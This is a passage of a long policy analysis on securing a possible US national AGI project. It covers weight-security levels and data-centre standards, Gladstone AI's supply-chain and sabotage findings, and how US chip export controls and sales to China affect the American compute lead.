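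Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how long the delay is. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead with two years left in the race, and a theft would erase the lead. A 10% slowdown would shorten the lead by 2.4 months. If strict security made theft impossible, it would be worth that delay whenever the chance of theft without it was above 20%. With a 30% slowdown, the chance would have to be above 60%. A 50% slowdown would use up the whole lead. The 10% is Aschenbrenner's illustration, not a measurement, and Thiergart describes prohibitive productivity losses, which suggests that some measures would slow work by more.

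He also argues that starting early reduces disruption, because officials will eventually insist on strict security and laboratories will find it harder to adopt all at once. This is a strong argument for preparation, which the task force is trying to make possible, but a weaker one for imposing every measure now, while current models matter less than the ones he expects.

Isolation also affects who can pay for a cluster. Under the draft standard, an SL5 model can't serve the public because its network has no outside connections, but a $1 trillion cluster would need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the best models' value to come from research inside the laboratory. If this shift takes longer than they expect, companies will have a commercial reason to avoid SL5, and the case for public money will be stronger.

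### Where developers and rules stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or becoming solidly SL3, that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that some were well behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies, which don't publish such assessments.

Anthropic has its own scale, which requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability. ASL-3 protects weights against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers, as well as untargeted operations by states. Its measures include limits on outgoing traffic and two-party authorisation. ASL-3 is similar to RAND's SL3, but it excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. The exclusion used to cover only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state.

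Whether Anthropic meets even this level is disputed. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short of its own policy. Part of the disagreement is about whether employees of partner companies, who can physically reach the machines, could steal the weights. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the security arrangements. ASL-3 also isn't designed to stop the state attackers that are the main concern in plans for a national project.

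Existing data-centre standards don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of frontier training clusters. Most are designed as if the main danger lay in traffic entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, far more data moves between the chips, too fast for ordinary tools to inspect. The standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the portable copies of the model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a fault. When something looks wrong, operators may hesitate to investigate because stopping the cluster wastes expensive computing time.

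The foundation's analysis covers clusters with one owner and one user. A shared site such as Colossus 2 is harder to secure because each company has to trust the owner and the controls that separate it from the other companies.

The foundation recommends adapting the US government's general catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, until a standard for AI data centres exists. The SL5 draft, published a month later, adapts the catalogue for the highest security level, but it is voluntary. IAPS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop an official standard in stages, starting with current best practice. Governments could then write that standard into contracts and export licences. IAPS also wants companies to report breaches. Most are not required to, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

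Recent federal measures have done little to change this. The security conditions on leases of federal land ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the November 2026 export rule doesn't specify how well a site must protect model weights. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level. This could be a good bargain for a company waiting for electricity, but only if an independent party verified the company's security level.

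### What must come before construction

Laboratories can add some protections to a working cluster, such as two-person approval, better monitoring and limits on outgoing traffic, but others are much easier to include from the start. A continuous shielded enclosure, for example, affects the walls, floors and ceilings, and every opening for cables, power and cooling. The draft also calls for racks in the enclaves to have enough shielding to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether all of that shielding is necessary, or whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings, so a developer designing a site now would have to guess.

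The chips take even longer, because manufacturers must include the security features before they send a design to the factory, and developing those features takes years. A laboratory that waits until a new chip goes on sale is too late to influence its design. Checking suppliers and vetting staff for the highest clearance level must also begin well before a site opens.

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what an SL5 cluster would cost, but the cost of converting an existing cluster to SL5 is easier to approximate. At Colossus 2's prices, a gigawatt cluster costs about $38 billion. If its owner had to shut it down for six months to rebuild the shell, the idle capital would cost roughly $4.2 billion, on the earlier assumptions of 8% interest and chips that last four years. The owner would also have to pay for the construction work and would lose six months of research or revenue.

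Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 faster. Even the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. That target also falls after the start of the period in which Aschenbrenner expected AGI, so on his schedule a project might have to train its most important models before it could protect them.

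Pooling existing clusters would not solve the security problem, because they are in commercial buildings designed for other threats. The project could keep its best weights in a few new SL5 sites and use the older clusters for experiments that don't need those weights. The older clusters would still speed up research, but the project couldn't use them to train or run the protected models.

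## The Gladstone report on supply chains and sabotage

Equipment can be untrustworthy even in a secure building. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Gladstone AI published in April 2025, argues that a cluster on American soil can still depend on Chinese-made components and Taiwanese chips. China could tamper with the parts before they arrive, or stop sending them. Aschenbrenner cared more about the location of data centres than of factories, but Gladstone wants both in the United States, including the factories that make transformers, cables and cooling equipment.

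### A year of mostly anonymous interviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone, began the work after *Situational Awareness* was published. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, they said they weren't sure a national project was a good idea, but that somebody should work out in advance what it would involve. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces and intelligence veterans, laboratory researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024, they toured a working data centre with former special forces operators who looked for weaknesses.

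Outsiders can check only some of the report's claims. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, and many passages in the public version are blacked out. The figures on chip production come with public sources and simple arithmetic, but those on sabotage rest on what a few people said. The sabotage figures also vary. The data centre in the main example is valued at $2 billion in the report and $10 billion on the podcast.

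Some of the report's claims go beyond its evidence. The Harrises suspect that RSA, a widely used encryption method, is already broken or that security agencies expect it to be soon. They cite the government's move to new encryption standards, but those standards are a precaution against future quantum computers. This matters because the Harrises also report specialists' warnings that links between campuses in different states would be too vulnerable to use. The draft SL5 standard, however, allows encrypted links between sites, and a training run as large as the one Epoch AI describes would need them.

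OpenAI disputed another part of the evidence, a former researcher's claims that the company had left serious security flaws unfixed for months. The company said these claims appeared outdated, according to Perrigo's *TIME* article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Greg Allen of CSIS told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence was still far stronger than the companies' defences.

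### Following the parts

The table gives Gladstone's picture of the supply chain in April 2025.

| Part | Main dependence | Time needed to replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | TSMC in Taiwan | Short in principle, if TSMC's Arizona factory dropped other work |
| Packaging | TSMC in Taiwan | Until 2028 for a large Arizona plant |
| Server management chips | ASPEED in Taiwan | No estimate, since an American substitute has yet to be designed |
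| Transformers, generators and backup power | China, for many components | Years |
| Cooling equipment | China, for some components | Years |

Processors are less of a problem than they seem. TSMC's Arizona factory was due to start about 20,000 wafers a month. Gladstone assumes that 80% of the output is usable and that a wafer holds 60 H100s:

$$20{,}000 \times 12 \times 0.8 \times 60 \approx 11.5 \text{ million H100s a year}$$

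Aschenbrenner's figure of 35 H100s per wafer would give 8.4 million. Either number is substantial relative to the 13 million H100-equivalents that buyers worldwide received in 2025. But the factory was mostly making iPhone chips, so the government would have to persuade or compel TSMC to switch.

Packaging is the harder step. Almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so processors made in Arizona would mostly have to be packaged there. Intel could package about 5,000 wafers a month, much of it in North America. By Gladstone's method, that is 3.6 million H100s a year, so a United States cut off from Taiwan could finish less than a third of the processors that Arizona could make. Even that estimate is probably too high, because a packaged H100 includes memory and takes up more of a wafer than the processor alone. The planned Arizona packaging plant would handle 14,500 wafers a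 month, about a tenth of TSMC's target for 2028.

Server management chips are cheap and easy to overlook. Each one monitors a server's temperature and power, keeps working when the server is off, and has access to some of the server's most basic software. ASPEED makes about 70% of them, and its chips are in every Nvidia DGX server. An attacker who controlled one would have deep access to the machine. The Harrises expect that China already targets ASPEED, but they give no evidence that it has succeeded.

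Data-centre operators told Gladstone that some power and cooling components have no supplier outside China. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts of its own, also found a dependence on Chinese components, and Anthropic has listed imported parts among the risks to America's energy supply. According to a Control Global blog post, *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*, the American grid has about 300 large Chinese-made transformers.

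*America's Superintelligence Project* states in a footnote that new gas plants take five to seven years but could take just over two, and it blames regulation for most of the delay. Its main text adds that gas turbines are sold out and that this won't be fixed in time for the training runs of 2027. If so, deregulation alone would not supply the power for those runs.

### The story of the transformer back door

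Gladstone states as fact that Chinese-made transformers have arrived with back doors, hidden electronics that let an outsider interfere with them. The public evidence is thin. Gladstone links to a story by the broadcaster CBN. Faithwire's *The Weak Link* (2021), which has a very similar headline, relies on one control-systems expert, Joe Weiss. Weiss had made the claim in a blog post in May 2020, ten days after Trump restricted foreign equipment in the power grid.

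*ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* (Conway, Lee and Shearer, 2020), an analysis for the security organisation SANS, gave the claim a credibility score of 0, which means "cannot be determined" rather than "false". Weiss had not named a source or published technical details. The type of attack he mentioned damages rotating machines such as generators, and no public research showed how a transformer could cause it.

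Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reports that federal officials did send a Chinese-built transformer to Sandia National Laboratories but never publicly explained what they found. E&E News reported that American companies had made most of the transformer's digital controls. The evidence for other equipment is somewhat better. Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* quotes a Reuters report that officials had found unexplained communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters's sources were also anonymous, and it couldn't establish how many devices officials had examined.

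Conway and colleagues thought sabotage through the supply chain was possible but unattractive. An attacker can't easily correct a mistake in a device that has already shipped, needs some way to trigger it, and would ruin its country's export trade if anyone discovered the sabotage. The risk to exports would matter less if China's leaders thought the United States was months from superintelligence. But China could then also delay American clusters by withholding parts, which requires no hidden electronics.

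### Cheap damage and long waits

After the tour, one former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data centre. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Gladstone withheld the method and the component because the weakness still existed. The Harrises say that simple additions costing a few hundred thousand dollars would block the cheapest versions of the attack. They also told Perrigo about an attempted attack on a similar data centre that would have shut it for months had it succeeded.

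Most of the loss comes from the wait for a replacement. Suppose an attack destroys a $3 million part and idles a $2 billion data centre. At the 8% interest and four-year chip life assumed earlier, the idle capital would cost about $440 million a year, nearly 150 times the price of the part. Keeping a spare would cost $240,000 a year in interest, which would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a year-long outage were above about one in 1,800. The owner would have to order the spare early, though, because it comes from the same backlogged factories.

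In a race, the lost time matters more than the money. The compute at the world's largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a cluster that was the largest when it shut down would have less than a third of the leader's compute when it reopened a year later. This would be a disaster for a project with one cluster, but the country would lose little of its compute, since even Colossus 2 has only about 4% of what the United States was on course to have by the end of 2026.

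A rival that makes the replacement parts could also prolong the outage. Gladstone expects deliveries from China to slow "mysteriously" as China diverts equipment to its own data centres. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, since the delays would, according to Gladstone, look like ordinary shortages. A DX rating would give an American project priority only with suppliers in the United States.

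Sabotage could also lead to theft. A project that lost its most secure site would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where its weights would be easier to steal. RAND's security levels cover only theft, so a site could meet them and still be easy to disable.

### Starting now or waiting for clean parts

The Gladstone report warns that a project built with existing parts might contain Chinese sabotage devices, but moving the supply chains would take years that the project may not have. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from the mine to the installation of each component. The Harrises accept that this is impossible in practice and say the risk isn't a reason to hold back. They recommend securing the supply chain now, before anyone decides on a project.

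By the Gladstone report's own figures, waiting for a fully trusted supply makes little sense for parts whose failure would only shut down the cluster. Such a supply would take several years to establish, while one successful attack would delay the project by six months to a year. A project that started immediately and lost its cluster once could still finish before one that waited, particularly if it kept spares.

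Parts that could expose or alter the model pose a different risk. Tampering with them might go unnoticed, and the project could then rely on a model that a rival had compromised. A former Israeli intelligence operative told the Harrises that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian back door in its weights. This risk is a reason to replace the server management chips and secure the processors before dealing with the transformers. Gladstone proposes government research and purchase guarantees for an American management chip, and possibly similar guarantees for packaging by Intel and Amkor. It also mentions devices, still in development, that might make some components safe to use even after tampering.

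IAPS wants the Commerce Department first to map which data-centre components come from China, then to discourage their use through import rules and conditions on export licences. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* treats fast access to electricity as by far the most pressing need. These two goals conflict if utilities have to refuse Chinese transformers before factories elsewhere can supply enough.

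The Harrises argue that the spending would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away. This argument is more convincing for transformers and packaging plants than for chips.

### Sites, staff and oversight

*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends building new data centres on undeveloped land in the middle of the country, far from cities. Distance makes spying harder and would limit harm to residents if someone attacked the site. The report also recommends that former special forces operators help with the design, because some weaknesses are expensive to fix later. On the podcast, the Harrises called design choices that are hard to reverse "one-way doors". For example, a data hall may need several feet of empty space between the servers and the walls to keep stray signals from reaching an eavesdropper, and an owner who leaves too little may have to knock down walls to add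 more.

The proposals on staff are more contentious. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of frontier researchers at American laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. The Harrises say Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. They want detailed checks on family ties and travel, continuous monitoring, and legal protection for laboratories that dismiss people who fail. They also want a faster clearance process and more use of an existing programme that lets national laboratories hire foreigners.

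The Harrises acknowledge that these rules would raise constitutional problems and that the project would lose some of its best people. Screening by family ties would also exclude many people who had done nothing wrong. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, thought that the compromises to American values, the number of weaknesses to fix and the concentration of power were reasons to avoid a national project. He also doubted that the United States could soon bring the whole supply chain within its borders.

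Gladstone models its proposed oversight on the nuclear chain of command. Several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security or control of the AI, would have to approve major decisions. A technical expert with authority over the whole project would assess whether its models were becoming uncontrollable. Officials would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on company managers, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. The Energy Department would probably supervise, while private companies did most of the work. These rules would have to be in place before the project had a powerful model, because the people who controlled it might be able to resist new limits.

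### The timetable in 2026

In 2025, the Harrises thought the United States probably already had enough chips to train a superintelligence if one was possible within about two years. It has far more now, so a short project is less exposed to a sudden loss of Taiwanese supply than it was when Gladstone published its report.

The domestic supply chain is developing more slowly. The government's stake in Intel doesn't create packaging capacity by itself, and the large Arizona packaging plant wasn't due until 2028. The longest waits for combined-cycle gas turbines are now as long as Gladstone's upper estimate for building a whole gas plant. Concern about interruptions has also spread beyond plans for AGI. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority because federal agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI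 systems in data centres.

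## Denying chips to China while building at home

The United States withholds AI chips from China, which could slow an American project by withholding transformers and cooling equipment. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the US export controls as half of a "paired strategy". The other half is building more compute at home and among allies. The two belong together because the US compute lead over China is a ratio, and either policy can raise it.

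### What a sale does to the ratio

Epoch AI's estimates give the United States about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China 2 million, a ratio of 7.2.

A simple count of chips gives a much smaller lead. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, or about three to one. But many of the Chinese chips were weak. CSIS's list has 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and B20s (all of these are chips Nvidia designed to comply with the controls), and 1.9 million Ascend chips from Huawei. According to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has better memory. He also cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs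 60% as well as an H100. Even if every A800 and H800 counted as a full H100, the Chinese stock would come to roughly:

$$0.79 + \frac{1.9}{6} + (1.9 \times 0.6) \approx 2.2 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

That is close to the 2 million from Epoch's figures, so the ratio of seven is a reasonable starting point.

The table shows the effect two chip sales to China would have. The first is the sale of about 880,000 chips that the US government had approved by May 2026, and the second is a sale of 3 million H200s that McGuire considered. The table counts each chip as one H100. Its last column assumes that American buyers would otherwise have received the same chips.

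| Sale to China | Ratio if the chips are extra output | Ratio if they come out of American supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 880,000 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 million | 2.9 | 2.3 |

If $U$ is the American stock and $C$ the Chinese one, the number of extra chips the United States needs to restore the ratio after selling 3 million is:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U}{C} \times \Delta C = 7.2 \times 3 \text{ million} \approx 21.6 \text{ million}$$

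American buyers were on course to add about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a sale of 3 million would have offset nearly a year of building. If China had instead added only the million chips in McGuire's middle forecast for Huawei in 2026, worth at most 600,000 H100s, the ratio would have doubled to about 15. That figure is an upper limit because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and smuggled chips.

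With a lead of seven to one, keeping one chip out of China improves the ratio as much as building seven at home. This calculation assumes that the ratio is what matters, which CSIS disputes. It argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs, and that it could already supply them when those runs used about 100,000 chips. On this view, denial has its main effect later, when a single frontier model needs millions of chips and China can no longer gather enough from small supplies.

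### The controls since 2022

The October 2022 rule stopped exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. It also covered computers containing such chips and some of the equipment used to make the chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. A revision in October 2023 stopped those sales too, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.

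In December 2024, the US government extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. The aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government had not settled on a replacement afterwards, and companies didn't know which parts of the rule still applied.

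In 2025, the Trump administration banned direct sales of the H20 chip to China and then reversed the ban, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had allowed China to buy.

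### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and remains in force. It is an interim final rule, so officials can still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. Companies must comply in the meantime, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes.

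The rule's main provision limits how much computing a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence, which extends the controls from buying chips to renting them. Data centres that were already over the limit of about 750 H100s have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

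The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their own access to chips. The same document formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after officials stopped defending it.

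The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be hard to police. Data centres don't need a licence to provide computing for these systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. The same chips can also train language models, so an inspector would have to check what a customer runs as well as how much computing it rents.

The Bureau also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau reasons that the earlier rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and that a rented chip serves such an entity. The earlier rule didn't expressly cover renting, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

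Congress may go further. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has introduced a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

### Three million dies from Taiwan

Huawei's biggest known gain from evading the controls came from TSMC, which McGuire reports illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. A proxy company ordered the dies because Huawei couldn't order them under its own name.

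The Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 3 million are enough for 1.5 million chips. At 60% of an H100 each, they would provide:

$$\frac{3 \text{ million}}{2} \times 0.6 = 0.9 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

That is nearly half of the Chinese stock at the end of 2025. Without those dies, which Huawei got through a single failure to identify a customer, the American lead would have been about 13 to one instead of seven to one. The true effect was probably smaller, because Huawei may not have had enough memory to turn every die into a working chip.

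The breach also makes Chinese factories look better than they are. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most, perhaps all, of the dies in Huawei's best chips. One of his reasons is that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if Chinese factories had been making the 910C in quantity.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the rules for chip factories. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways to show otherwise. This will hurt some honest designers. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for companies in countries such as Israel, whose designers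 can no longer count as authorised.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable figure for smuggling, and CSIS left smuggled chips out of its totals because it couldn't count them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

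Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department has investigated over possible smuggling. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a hostile commentary on the chipmaker, cites Bloomberg's finding from customs records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had received about 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. The count does not show whether any of them went on to China. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?*, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the media reports lack verifiable evidence.

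In the extreme case that every one of those processors reached China and each matched 2.5 H100s, China would gain 340,000 H100-equivalents, and the ratio would fall from 7.2 to about 6.2. Losing that much compute through one customer would be serious, but it is well under half of what the TSMC dies could provide.

Chinese companies may have gained more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. They couldn't buy the best chips, but until November 2026 they appeared to be free to rent them abroad. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, importing far more than would be expected for their economies. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted more than 1.1 million accelerators for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Head Topics, but American officials rejected the applications.

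The bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is equivalent to 1 to 1.4 million H100s at Berg and Ho's price of about $45,000 each. Some of those lost sales might have had nothing to do with Chinese tenants, but rented access could still plausibly have added as much compute each year as the TSMC dies provided in total.

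The Chinese stock of 2 million counts chips by location, so it excludes chips rented abroad. China has therefore had more usable compute than the ratio of seven implies.

### What China can make

The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with the company's plans put it as high as 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 of its 910C chips, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. A lack of high-bandwidth memory caused the shortfall, so the December 2024 control seems to have cut Huawei's possible output by more than half.

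McGuire combined such estimates with the two companies' published product plans. His high case doubles Huawei's output in his middle case.

| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, high case | High case as a share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

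In this forecast, Huawei's chip count grows faster than Nvidia's, but its share of computing power falls because Nvidia's chips improve much more. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and under the published plans they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei doesn't expect to have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027.

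These forecasts date from December 2025 and cover only one Chinese company, so they understate national production. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips were taking over the home market by August 2026. This is consistent with McGuire, because domestic chipmakers can dominate a market that foreign companies can barely enter and still produce far less than its buyers want.

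### The H200 sales that hardly happened

McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia and AMD asked for permission to export 3.44 million chips, and officials had approved 879,868 by May 2026. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent got all 150,000 it wanted.

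It is unclear how strictly officials judged the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Head Topics also reports that Nvidia planned to involve in its China business two companies that Mast describes as suspected fronts for smuggling.

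Few of the chips arrived. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records up to May carry the label "Approved, not shipped". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August, China's government let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason.

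Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales, which were at most about $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is about $5,500 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either the buyers had not yet paid for most of the chips or the number is too high.

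At an assumed $30,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy 110,000 H200s. These chips would lower the ratio from 7.2 to 6.8, compared with 2.9 for the sale McGuire feared. For most of 2026, the main obstacle to these sales was the Chinese government.

### Does denial strengthen Chinese chipmakers?

Huang argues that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He accepts that national security requires some limits. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have commercial interests in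 the policy. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers.

Events since 2022 partly support Huang. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, so Huawei earns revenue and engineers learn to use its products. But China's push for self-sufficiency began long before the controls. The congressional commission's estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment starts in 2014.

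His claim about dependence has held up less well. When Washington offered the H20 and then the much better H200, Beijing restricted imports of both and encouraged companies to use domestic chips. A government that turns away chips its own companies have ordered is already protecting its chipmakers, whatever American policy is. McGuire argued that China had almost certainly refused the H20 to bargain for something better, but that looks less convincing now that China has also kept out most of the H200s.

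Chip controls give Huawei customers, but controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit what it can make for them. According to McGuire, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, has been stuck on a process that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. While that limit lasts, extra demand can raise Huawei's prices more easily than its output.

Huang's argument would be much stronger if China learned to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment, because sales in a protected market would fund rapid growth. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing a prototype machine that prints chips with extreme ultraviolet light and hoped to use it for mass production in 2027. Such claims are hard to verify, and McGuire saw no sign of such a breakthrough in Huawei's published plans.

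Whether to sell chips to China also depends on how soon AGI arrives. A sale adds to China's compute immediately, while any resulting weakening of Chinese chipmakers would take years to show. Someone who expects the decisive period to start by 2028 has little reason to accept that tradeoff. If it starts in the late 2030s, the strength of China's chip factories could matter more than a few million chips that will have worn out by then.

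### Does lost revenue slow building?

Nvidia also argues that exports strengthen the American industry. Kessler similarly said in January 2026 that H200 sales under controlled conditions would benefit the American "technology ecosystem". If American companies use their Chinese earnings to build more at home, a sale could in principle increase both American and Chinese compute.

Revenue from selling chips to China would buy too little American compute to preserve the US lead. If Nvidia sold China an H200 for $30,000 and spent all of the money on American compute at $45,000 per H100-equivalent, it could buy two-thirds of an H100-equivalent, but the United States would need seven for each H200 sold. Tax revenue would buy even less, because Washington takes only 25%. The $2.4 billion of sales would yield about $600 million in tax, enough for roughly 13,000 H100s.

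There is also little sign that a lack of Chinese revenue has held Nvidia back. China provided 20 to 25% of its revenue before the controls. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, customers based in China accounted for about 8%, or $7.9 billion, according to Observer. H200s made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue that quarter, so most of the $7.9 billion came from other products or from chips for data centres outside China. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that even the new limits on rented access would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

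Her statement holds only while demand exceeds supply. If investors lost confidence in AI and orders fell, Chinese customers could keep factories busy that would otherwise cut production. The case for selling would then be stronger than in 2026, though China would get its chips just as American companies were buying fewer.

### When exports compete with building

During a shortage, a chip sold to China or the Gulf is one that a domestic project can't have. The administration recognised this in its January 2026 conditions for H200 exports, which Financial Express lists. Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number of chips that American customers receive for domestic use.

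The first condition is hard to meet in a shortage, because H200s need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that American buyers want used for newer chips. The second condition is too loose to protect the compute lead. It allows one chip for China for every two at home, but keeping a seven-to-one lead means exporting no more than one for every seven. The cap would tighten, though, as American customers moved to newer chips and bought fewer H200s.

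Denying chips to China can also make it harder to build at home. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA. If China withheld electrical equipment, the controls would have slowed both countries.

Limits on rented access create less of a conflict, since a chip that can't be rented to a Chinese customer in Malaysia becomes available to someone else. But the rule doesn't reserve the chip for the United States. An American cloud company can still install it in Malaysia for other customers if it files the required reports. Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether this will become policy.

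## Whether more compute keeps a rival behind

The American lead in chips helps a national AGI project only if it keeps China's models behind. Plans for such a project assume that more compute produces better models, and that better models give the leader a long enough head start to matter. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to ten months behind American ones, a smaller gap than the American lead in chips would at first suggest.

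### What a ratio is worth in months

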